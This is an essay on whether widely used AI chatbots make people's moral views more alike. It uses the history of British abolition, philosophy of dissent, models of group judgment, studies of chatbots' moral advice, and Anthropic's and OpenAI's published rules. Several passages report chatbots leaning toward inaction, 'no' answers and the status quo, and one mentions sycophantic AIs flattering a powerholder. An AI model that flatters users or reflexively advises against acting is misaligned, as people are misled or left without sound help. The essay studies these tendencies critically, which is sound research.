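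Qiu and colleagues tested the models with 5,104 questions about moral rules, values and worldviews. On worldviews, models of distant centuries generally differed more than models of neighboring centuries. On the five moral foundations, all nine models gave very similar results. The researchers suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but the same result would appear if Llama 3's modern values had survived the extra training. They acknowledge that the models have limited ability to reflect historical values.

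An "eighteenth-century" model also can't stand in for an advisor of 1750, because it is trained on text from the whole century. Its training data may include both defenses of the slave trade from the 1740s and abolitionist pamphlets from the 1780s, and grouping texts by century hides what changed between them.

### Could an AI anticipate moral progress?

The researchers' larger aim was to find ways to train an AI that does not hold its users back. In their most relevant test, a model representing people learns from both the model of the next century and an AI that has been learning people's values. At each step, the researchers score how closely the model of people resembles the models of the actual centuries, giving more weight to later ones.

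Researchers compared an AI that follows people's current values with one that extends past trends to predict later values. The best predictive method scored 38.96 out of 45, and following scored 36.65 with the same training technique. With a different technique, following scored 38.65, so the choice of technique mattered almost as much as the attempt at prediction. The researchers describe the results as exploratory.

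The scoring also counts whatever happened later as progress. British ships carried far more captives in the eighteenth century than in the seventeenth. An AI that extended the trend from 1650 to 1750 might have predicted still wider acceptance of slavery, and it would have been right for several decades. The researchers say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. They also acknowledge a deeper difficulty. Extending a trend cannot easily produce a new moral concept, and new concepts seem to have driven much of past progress.

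### Do today's chatbots favor what already exists?

An advisor that preferred existing arrangements could hold back change without sharing any particular belief from the past. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested for this preference in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). In the main result, reported in the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), models said yes 70% of the time when users asked whether to proceed with a plan already in place and 34% of the time when the plan was new.

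ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) tested six chatbots on 24 policy dilemmas about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. It presented each dilemma with the trade-off set at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, once as a new policy and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts per chatbot. In one pair, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot says no. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot says to keep it.

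An advisor that judged only the trade-off would say yes equally often in both versions. The 36-point gap means the answers differed in at least 36% of the matched pairs. ScholarPeer reports that the odds of a yes were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The overall percentages give an odds ratio of only about 4.5, probably because the larger figure comes from a statistical model that compares matched cases. The choice of chatbot accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so switching to another would not have helped users much.

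The study found no strong sign of the preference in advice about recipes or home heating. Even in policy, some preference for existing arrangements is reasonable, because people have adapted to the current policy and repealing it has costs. The prompts did not mention these costs, but a sensible advisor might assume them.

People also favor the status quo, so the models need to be compared with human advisors. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' answers to moral dilemmas with people's. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, even when acting might help more people. They also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. *Large Language Models as Simulated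 Economic Agents* (2023) found a similar status quo bias in a budgeting task without moral content. Five models divided transport safety money between cars and highways, and all of them favored whichever split the researchers described as current, though GPT-4o did so less than the others.

An advisor that favored the status quo would have helped preserve the slave trade in 1750 and its abolition after 1807. Such a preference slows moral decline as well as moral progress, so whether it helps or harms a society depends on how good the existing arrangements are.

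### Why the powerful did not correct themselves

Anderson's explanation of abolition begins with how power distorts moral judgment. People with power over others rarely face objections from them and can punish or ignore those who do object, so they come to mistake what they want for what is right. Planters and merchants heard the moral arguments against slavery for decades, and most were not persuaded.

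In Anderson's account, campaigners made progress through what she calls contentious politics, which included petitions, boycotts, court cases and revolts that made demands the people in power had to answer. Revolts and escapes also contradicted the claim that enslaved people accepted their condition. According to the University of Bath, her lecture explores how movements can change norms by establishing new ways of living that support their moral claims.

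Emancipation tested the planters' warnings that freed people would not work and that the colonies would collapse. In 1834 most colonies made people who had been enslaved keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", while Antigua freed everyone at once. Campaigners who visited in 1837 cited Antigua as evidence that immediate freedom worked, and the apprenticeships ended in 1838.

This is one country's history, and other countries ended slavery through civil war or by decree, so it is weak support for a general law of moral change. But it raises a problem that more varied chatbots would not solve. A planter could end a conversation with an advisor that criticized him more easily than he could ignore a petition with thousands of names or workers who refused to work.

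Chatbots could affect this kind of politics by changing how people write their demands. In the experiment on money and happiness, heavy AI users wrote more essays that took no side. A petition against the slave trade that gave the planters' concerns equal space might have sounded fairer and been easier for Parliament to set aside.

### Arguments for keeping dissent

The classic defense of dissent is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that an unpopular opinion may be true, as the Quakers' was in 1750, or it may be partly true and supply something the common view lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it will hold the right view as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it. He adds that people should be free to try different ways of life, which he calls experiments in living, because they learn things from trying them that they cannot learn from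 argument alone.

The first two reasons give us cause to worry about any advisor that makes minority views rarer. The third applies even to an advisor whose moral views are perfect. If everyone opposed slavery only because a chatbot had told them to, they might not recognize forced labor when it appeared under another name, such as apprenticeship.

In *Moral Progress* (2021), Philip Kitcher treats progress as solving problems, not as moving toward a known goal. Societies have often failed to hear the people who suffer under their rules, and have sometimes taught those people to accept them. He proposes actively looking for complaints and discussing them with everyone affected, using accurate information and with a willingness to understand each other. An advisor could help by explaining a complaint to people who would otherwise never hear it. It could also do harm by persuading the person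 complaining that the situation is normal.

Evan Williams's *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) explains why dissent matters even to people who are satisfied with their society. Most past societies did something terrible that most of their members thought acceptable, and it would be surprising if ours were an exception. A society can also be wrong about many separate questions, such as who counts morally or what we owe to strangers. If there were, for example, ten such questions, each with an independent 5% chance of grave error, the chance of at least one grave error would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Williams concludes that societies should put more effort into finding their errors and keep their institutions flexible enough to correct them.

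These philosophers mostly value disagreement as a way of finding better moral views. Amélie Oksenberg Rorty (1992), in *The Advantages of Moral Diversity*, argues that it is also useful in everyday life. She thinks we are better off living among people whose habits and priorities differ from our own, provided that shared principles and institutions prevent chaos. People can interpret those principles differently and justify them with different reasons as long as they succeed in cooperating, and some principles work best if they remain ambiguous.

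The campaign against the slave trade fits her description well. Quakers, evangelical Anglicans and manufacturers could sign the same petition for different reasons, without agreeing on which was best. If they had all learned one justification from the same advisor, the campaign might have lost supporters who found it unconvincing. Rorty also suggests that some moral conflicts are failures of practical cooperation. That does not fit the conflict between planters and the people they enslaved, because the planters' project depended on denying enslaved people any choice.

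Moral progress depends on more than disagreement. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people tend to extend moral concern to outsiders when they feel safe and withdraw it when they perceive threats such as disease, violence or scarcity. The reaction to the French Revolution in the 1790s fits this pattern. If they are right, a frightened society with very diverse opinions could make less progress than a secure one whose members mostly agree.

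### When sharing results too quickly does harm

Kevin Zollman's model of scientific communities, published in 2007 and developed in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), shows how a group can lose a good idea by agreeing too soon. Each scientist chooses between an established treatment, A, and a new one, B. They all know that A works half the time, but not whether B is slightly better or slightly worse. Scientists who think B is probably better test it on a batch of patients, while the others use A, which produces no new evidence about B. Everyone then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

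Even if B is better, a run of bad luck can make it look worse. When everyone sees the same unlucky results, they may all give up on B at once, leaving nobody to discover the mistake. Zollman found that groups in which each scientist saw only a few others' results were slower but more likely to settle on the better treatment.

A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose B works 50.1% of the time, and ten scientists know that its success rate is either that or 49.9%. Each starts 52% confident that B is better and tests it on 1,000 patients. If they share all their results, they will all abandon B if it works for fewer than 4,990 of the 10,000 patients. The expected number is 5,010, but chance will put it below 4,990 about 34% of the time.

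If nobody shares anything, each scientist has about a 23% chance of giving up on B after the first round. The chance that all ten do so is 0.23^10, less than one in a million. Some of the others may give up later, and those who have given up will never hear that B is better. This is why Zollman's groups do best with a little sharing.

He illustrates the problem with the history of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, and researchers largely gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers.

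In reply, Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the model's settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that limited sharing helps only when the group is small, the batches are small and the two options are almost equally good. Otherwise, full sharing does as well or better because it is faster. Likewise, in the calculation above, if B works 55% of the time and the scientists know that its rate is either 55% or 45%, the chance that ten scientists who share everything abandon B after one round is practically zero.

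It is unclear which side of this debate applies to moral advice. Difficult moral questions resemble Zollman's cases in that the evidence is noisy and the better answer is often not obvious. But chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, not ten, and according to the reply, sharing is less risky in larger groups. Size helps only if many people keep trying the unpopular option, so it would help less if one advisor persuaded nearly all of them to stop.

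The model also assumes that the options produce results people can count. Antigua's immediate emancipation nearly met this condition, because visitors could see whether people worked and the island was peaceful. In 1750 no British colony had tried it, so a reader would have found no evidence about a free sugar island.

### How many different people should hold power

*The value of moral diversity*, an essay from the research group Forethought, tries to estimate how much moral diversity is best. It considers a future in which a rapid advance in AI, or "intelligence explosion", leaves a limited number of people in control of most resources. The essay estimates that it would be best to have 10,000 to 1,000,000 people in power, if they differed from each other as much as randomly chosen people do today.

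The first benefit of larger numbers is a better chance of including rare people who are strongly motivated to pursue the right values. The essay calls them "bodhisattvas", a Buddhist term. Most powerholders would care mainly about nearby resources, so a few bodhisattvas could cheaply acquire distant parts of the universe and use them well. They would have to share these with "rivals", who want the same resources for incompatible purposes. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the fraction of the possible value achieved is

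B ÷ (B + R).

In the essay's example, one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The table shows what this implies.

| Powerholders | Chance of at least one bodhisattva | Average share of possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |

Beyond about 10,000 people, adding more makes little difference in this example. With rarer bodhisattvas, the gains continue up to about a million.

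The second benefit is moral trade, in which people with different values make deals that leave each better off by their own standards. Suppose everyone values a pound spent on their own project 1,000 times as much as a pound spent on a shared good. Nobody acting alone would pay for the shared good. But if more than 1,000 people agree to give a pound each, each person gains more from the total than they lose by giving. In general, if each person values a pound spent on the shared good m times as much as a pound spent on their own project, the deal needs more than 1/m people.

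Diversity may also improve moral reflection. A lone dictator may hear only from flatterers, including sycophantic AIs, so according to the essay, most of the gain from honest disagreement would probably come from going from one powerholder to between 10 and 100. Larger groups, up to about 10,000, are more likely to include someone who would make the best case for a rare set of values.

The main drawback is that a larger group is more likely to include a "destroyer", someone both able and willing to ruin the future for everyone. Adding destroyers to the bodhisattva model lowers the ideal number to about 10,000. The essay considers it rather unlikely that one person could do this and gives the risk less weight. It also stresses that its figures depend heavily on guesses, and its best guess is that the ideal number is above the range its models produce.

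The estimate gives reasons why rare values can be worth far more than their share of the population suggests, which is also the main lesson of the abolition case. It assumes that people differ from one another as much as they do now, and homogenization would reduce that difference. A billion chatbot users are therefore not necessarily diverse enough to be safe, even though they outnumber a million powerholders.

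The estimate doesn't show how alike chatbot users could become before society lost something important. It concerns people who already control resources, whereas the early abolitionists had little power and had to persuade others. Its account of trade also fits their situation badly, because the planters profited from what the abolitionists wanted to end.

Parliament eventually made something like a moral trade with the slave owners. The act of 1833 gave them £20 million in compensation, roughly 40% of the government's annual spending. The people they had enslaved received no compensation and had no part in the bargain. Moral trade can settle a conflict between powerful groups while ignoring people who have no power to trade with.

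### When progress ends a disagreement

The abolition case also supports the opposite argument, that moral homogenization is sometimes moral progress. Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) begins with the observation that nobody debates the morality of slavery any more, although preachers once praised it in their sermons. A study that measured only how much moral views vary would have recorded the end of proslavery opinion as a loss.

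Much of the disagreement over the slave trade in the 1790s came from self-interest rather than a search for truth. Merchants in Liverpool and members of Parliament with plantations had money at stake, and many other people believed in African inferiority because it was convenient. Their arguments lengthened the debate without improving it. During that decade British ships carried tens of thousands of captives across the Atlantic every year. If an advisor consulted by everyone had persuaded Parliament to abolish the trade in 1792 instead of 1807, it would have spared several hundred thousand people, and the loss of some proslavery pamphlets would have been trivial by comparison.

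Mill accepted part of this argument. He expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved, and thought this number was almost a measure of human well-being. He worried that people would lose their grasp of the reasons for these doctrines, so he wanted teachers to find a substitute for real opponents, such as presenting the objections as forcefully as a committed critic would, which a chatbot might do well.

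Zollman also concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to test the options and then ends. In his model, communities kept disagreeing and failed to settle on the better treatment when their members held stubborn beliefs and shared little information.

This reply works only if we know which disagreements deserve to end. An advisor of 1750 would have treated the lawfulness of the slave trade as settled, and its users would have had no reason to doubt it. Agreement among many people is good evidence only if they judged the question independently, rather than all consulting the same advisor.

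How a disagreement ends also matters. In Britain, the proslavery side lost after decades in which its defenders could speak and the testimony of formerly enslaved people reached a wide public. The near-consensus of 1750 had never faced such a test.

Sentience Institute, a research organization, studied British antislavery to draw lessons for the movement against animal farming. Some people reject the comparison, and the campaigners may be wrong. But if chatbots gave everyone the same mild answer about eating meat, neither side would have to answer the other's strongest argument, and widespread agreement with the chatbots' answer would be weak evidence that it was right.

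## An AI advisor rated against a newspaper ethics columnist

People's moral views growing more alike could be an improvement if today's chatbots judge moral questions better than their users do, because people who move toward a chatbot's position would then usually move toward a better one. An advisor trained on respectable opinion in 1750, by contrast, would have spread the errors of its time. The best-known evidence that today's chatbots might judge better than their users is a comparison with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a weekly column in the New York Times Magazine.

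The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two studies by Danica Dillion and colleagues. In one, 501 US adults rated explanations of moral judgments, some by GPT-3.5-turbo and some by other participants. They found the model's explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful. In the other, 900 people rated Appiah's and GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, with no significant difference in nuance. The researchers had not told participants that an AI had written some of the texts, but participants often recognized which ones.

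In the preprint's title, GPT-4o "outperforms" the ethicist. In the title of the version Scientific Reports published in 2025, the model "rivals" him in "perceived" moral expertise, which is closer to what ratings can show.

### The same columnist, with expert judges

GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by testing an older model, GPT-4, on 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that differences in style would not decide the result. Their judges were 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, 69 MBA students and 100 people recruited online.

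Judges who rated one answer at a time, without knowing its source, found the two advisors about equally useful. GPT-4's estimated advantage was 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, but the data are compatible with anything from a 0.26-point advantage for Appiah to a 0.48-point advantage for GPT-4. Judges who saw both answers chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The online group chose it 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the students 51.3%, and only the online group's preference was statistically significant. Only 11 experts made these choices, too few to show much about what experts in general would prefer.

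A larger experiment with 642 online participants tested whether people would want an AI's advice at all.

| What participants saw | Share of choices for the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 53.7% |

Part of the rise between the first two rows may come from a change in the question. People who saw only the dilemma said whose advice they would prefer, while the others said which answer was more useful. The difference between the last two rows is easier to interpret because only the labels changed. The labeled comparison, which slightly favored Appiah, is closer to everyday use because chatbot users know they are talking to an AI.

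On four less emotional dilemmas, such as whether to move beach gear that someone has left unattended, people became less willing to choose the AI after reading its advice. GPT-4's advice was more abstract than Appiah's, which told the reader plainly what to do.

### Why a better rating is not a better answer

The raters judged how good the advice seemed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, points out that someone who reads an answer quickly may reject a conclusion that Appiah reached after long thought. He thinks it is wrong to assume that the average verdict of online workers is more reliable than Appiah's. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist quoted in the same article, thinks that models already reason about morality far better than the average person because they have absorbed so much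 text. He may be right, but ratings by average people are a poor test of that claim.

Style may also explain part of GPT-4o's advantage, since it used more moral and more positive language than Appiah. In an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), US adults preferred GPT-4's moral evaluations to those of undergraduates. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes that preference to the writing. Meincke and colleagues matched Appiah's style, which reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a fluent writer can make weak advice persuasive in any style.

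People are not especially good at recognizing useful advice on other subjects either. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes experiments with a word-search game in which players coached by top scorers did no better than those coached by low scorers. It also warns that people tend to experience moral claims as facts, so advice with a lot of moral justification can seem especially compelling.

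Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked members of the public to compare answers to moral dilemmas by models, lay people and professional philosophers. The philosophers' answers did no better than the lay people's, which makes the columnist comparison harder to interpret. If philosophers are no better at everyday dilemmas, matching Appiah is a smaller achievement than it sounds. If they are better but the public could not tell, we cannot use public ratings to identify good moral advice.

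### Tests of moral competence

Researchers have started to look for tests that do not depend on popularity. *Beyond Verdicts*, a paper by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, surveyed 69 evaluations of models' moral abilities. Fifty-two compared models' answers with a reference answer, often the verdicts of online workers. Only ten tested whether a verdict fell within the range that reasonable people could accept, and none checked whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict.

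The three researchers object that most complicated moral questions have no agreed answer to compare a model's answer with. They suggest holding a model to the standard we apply to each other. Its verdicts should not be unreasonable, it should support them with adequate reasons and treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. Several advisors that disagree could all meet this standard, so meeting it would not make any of them the one everyone should follow.

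Nearly all the evaluations in the survey also used tidy cases that mention only what matters morally. Kilov and Hendy's team tested how much this helps the models. On 12 published dilemmas, GPT-4o's answers had about a 58% chance of beating a lay person's at identifying the morally relevant features. On 12 new dilemmas that buried those features among irrelevant details, GPT-4o did about as well as the lay people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers had only about a 41% chance of beating a lay person's. The researchers had picked the best of several human answers to each dilemma, which made the comparison harder for the models.

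Newer models seem to handle irrelevant material better. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, gave eight models 1,000 generated cases, with and without irrelevant details, emotional stories or unrelated chat history. These additions often changed how many morally relevant features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed similar. The test measures stability, so a model that overlooked the same broken promise in both versions would still pass. The researchers rely on earlier studies for evidence that models pick out the right features in cases without the added material.

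Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested the more basic question of whether a model's choices could come from any ranking of values at all. Someone who thinks betrayal is worse than desecration, desecration worse than cheating, and cheating worse than betrayal has no such ranking. The researchers gave each of five models 12 sets of questions asking which of two wrongs was worse. Only 36 of the 60 sets of answers fitted a single ranking even loosely, and 8 fitted one decisively. Reversing the order in which the two wrongs appeared changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons.

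Averaging each model's answers removed most of this instability. Four of the five models then ranked the wrongs in nearly the same order, with physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study had also put these two at the top and bottom. But the average rankings matched none of the individual sets. The researchers measured each model's immediate answer, without reasoning, so a chatbot that reasons before it replies may be steadier.

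### The case for welcoming convergence

None of these tests shows that chatbots usually give bad moral advice, and there are good arguments for welcoming some convergence on their defaults.

The defaults may be better than the typical user's view when they ask. People often face moral questions when they are angry, hurried or likely to gain from one of the answers. If a man is deciding whether to repay a loan from his brother, his friends will probably take his side. A chatbot has no stake in the outcome, although it may be sycophantic. Supporters of AI moral advisors expect them to be more consistent and impartial than people, according to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*. The defaults also seem fairly close to ordinary opinion. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports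 that two models' ratings of 60 situations correlated highly with those of 940 people. However, the models tended to rate good acts as better and bad acts as worse than people did.

Much of the variety in moral opinion is also not worth keeping. For example, someone may think depression is a moral failing only because a parent said so. If a chatbot explains what depression is and she changes her mind, moral views become slightly more alike and society loses nothing of value.

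Moral agreement can be useful in itself. A clerk who refuses bribes in an office where everyone else takes them loses money and may anger colleagues, but refusing is easy where everyone expects honesty. Chatbots that condemn bribery in every language, as the one in the multilingual audit nearly did, could strengthen that expectation. The gain may be small, because most people already condemn bribery, and those who pay bribes often do so because they see no other way to get a permit or a hospital bed.

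People also welcome some past moral convergence, including the end of support for slavery and the spread of human rights. No country voted against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights when the United Nations adopted it in 1948. Its supporters came from different religious and political traditions and justified the same rights in different ways. People who agree on a verdict for different reasons have more room to correct it than people who also share a chatbot's reasons.

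These arguments justify convergence on questions where the default is good. Whether people should welcome convergence more widely depends on how often the advisor is right and how well people would do without it.

### One hundred and one judges

Suppose 101 people consider a question that has one right and one wrong answer. Each is right with probability 0.6, and they judge independently, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The chance that the majority is right is the chance that at least 51 of them are:

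P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k), summed from k = 51 to 101, which is about 0.98.

On average about 61 people will be right. The majority can be wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is more than two standard deviations below the average. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result that if each person is more likely to be right than wrong and they judge independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

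Now suppose that all 101 people copy an advisor who is right 90% of the time. Each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the majority's falls from 98% to 90%, because everyone now makes the same mistakes. If the advisor is right 99% of the time, both the individuals and the majority become more accurate. Copying therefore makes the majority more reliable only if the advisor is right more than 98% of the time.

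The next table shows what happens if each person copies the 90% advisor with some fixed probability and otherwise judges alone.

| Chance that a person copies | Average person is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% |
| 5% | 62% | 99% |
| 20% | 66% | 93% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

A little copying makes the majority slightly more reliable, but by the time half the people copy, the majority is no more reliable than the advisor. When the advisor is wrong, about 50 of 100 people copy the mistake and about 20 of the others make it on their own, which leaves about 30 who are right.

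If the 101 people divided themselves evenly among five advisors, each right 90% of the time and making independent mistakes, the majority would be right about 99% of the time, though each person would still be right 90% of the time. The loss with a single advisor therefore comes from everyone sharing the same mistakes, and taking advice doesn't harm the group if the advisors' mistakes differ.

The majority's accuracy matters for questions that a society settles together, such as whether to legalize euthanasia, but much less for private decisions. If someone asks whether to tell a friend about a partner's affair, that person's own accuracy counts, and an advisor who is right 90% of the time is a clear improvement on 60%.

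### When people do not judge independently

The 98% figure depends mainly on people's moral opinions being independent, and they are not, because people learn them from the same families, churches, schools and newspapers. Suppose that on 80% of questions each person is right with probability 0.7, but on the other 20% most people share a prejudice and each is right with probability only 0.2. The average person is still right 60% of the time. But the majority is right only about 80% of the time, because it is wrong on the questions where people share the prejudice, and adding more people does not help. In this case, an advisor who was right 90% of the time would improve both the individuals and the majority.

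However, a chatbot learns from text that these same people wrote. If it makes its mistakes on the questions where they are prejudiced, it will be right 80% of the time. Anyone who copies it will improve from 60% to 80%, and the majority will still be right 80% of the time, so copying appears to do no harm. But on each question where people are prejudiced, about 20 of the 101 used to have the right answer, and now none of them do, so nobody is left to persuade the others.

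The example also assumes that people are right more often than not. If each person were right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 independent people would be right about 2% of the time, and copying almost any advisor would be better.

### When there is no single right answer

These percentages are meaningless if a question has no right answer. Some answers may still be bad, such as those that ignore the person who gets hurt, and a chatbot that steers people away from them does some good. But among the reasonable answers, copying the chatbot would reduce variety without making anyone more accurate. The same applies when the right answer differs from person to person. Whether to leave a safe job to look after a parent depends on the job, the parent and the person, so giving everyone the same answer would be wrong for some.

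Robinson (2024), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes three ways of handling moral disagreement: applying a moral theory and largely ignoring who disagrees, looking for a compromise, and treating the pattern of disagreement as evidence of the moral truth. The example of the 101 judges uses the third approach. Robinson argues that the choice among the approaches should depend on the moral risks. Copying an advisor also makes a compromise harder to find, because a compromise has to start from what people think, and people who repeat an advisor's view no longer reveal their own.

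Even if there are right answers to moral questions, nobody has a list of them to score an advisor against. MedEthEx, an early medical ethics program, learned from one professional ethicist's judgments. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that the program could only approximate that ethicist's judgments, and could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Likewise, a chatbot that agreed with Appiah 90% of the time would closely match his judgments, but that would mean it was right 90% of the time only if he were never wrong.

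### Mistakes that advisors share

Researchers can still find some mistakes without knowing the right answers, because an advisor that contradicts itself must be wrong at least once. Cheung and colleagues measured such contradictions in the study described earlier, which found that models lean toward inaction and answering "no". They compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people.

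404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model tends to say no both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. In everyday dilemmas based on "Am I the Asshole" posts, reversing the question produced an average gap between yes and no of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

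If the two versions of each question were exact opposites, these gaps limit how accurate the models could have been, whatever the right answers are. A 33.7-point gap means that at least about a third of the question pairs got contradictory answers. One answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, so the model was wrong at least 17% of the time. The smallest gap implies an error rate of at least 5%. The four models were therefore right on these questions at most 83% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, which is below the 98% that the 101 independent judges achieve.

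The preference for inaction is harder to call a mistake. In questions that set self-interest against helping others, people chose the more altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it required none. Many moral traditions hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, which could justify some caution about acting. Advising people to stay in a job that helps others but not to take one is harder to defend.

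Both biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. PsyPost reports that a version of Llama 3.1 without this training did not show them, and neither did a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Chatbot training relies partly on people's ratings of answers, so ratings similar to those that put GPT-4o level with Appiah or ahead of him may have helped create the biases. Maximilian Maier, a co-author of the study, concludes that ratings are not enough to detect such problems and that researchers need to test directly for inconsistent answers.

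More recent models contradict themselves in more complicated ways. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates the course of action a model favors from the effects of how the question and answer options are presented. A model that answers "no" might oppose the act, or it might be biased toward the word "no" or toward whichever option comes second. Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 dilemmas, varying the direction of the question, the order of the options and their labels over 1.35 million trials.

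The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the answer words and their order. Several of the newest models gave consistent answers when Huang simply reversed the question, but this was because other effects canceled out a pull toward one kind of verdict. All these effects were strongest on dilemmas where the model had no clear preference. Reasoning reduced some of them but not others. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that models' choices could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)".

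When Huang let the models answer in their own words, they took a clear position in 97.5% of replies, and these positions closely matched the stances he had measured separately. People usually describe a problem to a chatbot and get several paragraphs back, so they probably hear something closer to the model's stance than the yes-or-no tests suggest. This makes the ceiling of 83% to 95% less relevant to ordinary conversations. But the stance could still be wrong, and a stable, wrong stance would mislead all the model's users in the same direction.

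How much a mistake harms a group depends on the type of mistake. The effects of wording and order differed from model to model, so they would partly cancel out among people who use different chatbots. All four older models shared the preference for inaction, so switching among them would not have protected anyone from it.

### Agreement by deference

The 101 judges also show how much weaker agreement becomes as evidence when everyone has consulted the same advisor. Suppose the independent judges split 61 to 40. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are

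(0.6 ÷ 0.4)^(61 − 40), or about 5,000 to 1.

If 101 people all copy an advisor who is right 90% of the time, their unanimous agreement gives odds of only 9 to 1 that the answer is right, the same as the advisor's answer alone. If the advisor is right 99% of the time, the odds are still 99 to 1. An outsider who knew only the vote counts would probably find the unanimous group more convincing than a divided one.

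Most people do something between copying a chatbot's answer and judging alone. A user who reads the chatbot's argument, looks for a flaw and finds none adds some evidence that the answer is right, though less than someone who reached it without help. Critics of AI moral advisors want them to encourage this checking by asking questions and challenging assumptions instead of issuing verdicts. Appiah's column also gives one answer to a large audience, but most of its readers do not face the dilemma themselves and can treat his answer as something to argue about.

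Mill feared that people would hold verdicts without knowing the reasons for them, and such people may also find their verdicts harder to revise. A clerk who knows only that the chatbot condemned gifts to officials will not know what to do when a grieving family brings sweets to thank the office. If the clerk understood that bribes buy unfair treatment, they could see that the sweets are probably harmless.

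One reply is that a shared advisor is easier to correct than a population. The campaign against the slave trade took decades to change people's minds, while a developer could change a chatbot's default for everyone in one update. But someone has to notice the mistake first, most likely someone who still works through moral questions for themselves. An update could spread a new mistake just as quickly.

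## What developers' rules say about influencing many people at once

A developer can change a chatbot's moral default for everyone in one update, so the rules it trains the chatbot on affect everyone who asks for advice. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish their rules at length. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. OpenAI has revised its counterpart, the Model Spec, seven times since May 2024. On October 29, 2026 it reorganized the document around five values, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI wants its models to be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care.

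### What each company writes about scale

Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Claude may still share its views and call false claims false, but Anthropic wants it to favor approaches that help people reason well, and to avoid a "homogenization of views" and too much dependence on AI.

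OpenAI has written more about who has the authority to decide. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the October revision, explains why OpenAI's models should not choose which instructions to obey by judging what is good for society. If they used OpenAI's view of the good, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a similar warning from the October version that a model puts its own judgment in place of people's when it privately decides what someone "really" wants, or "what future society should choose".

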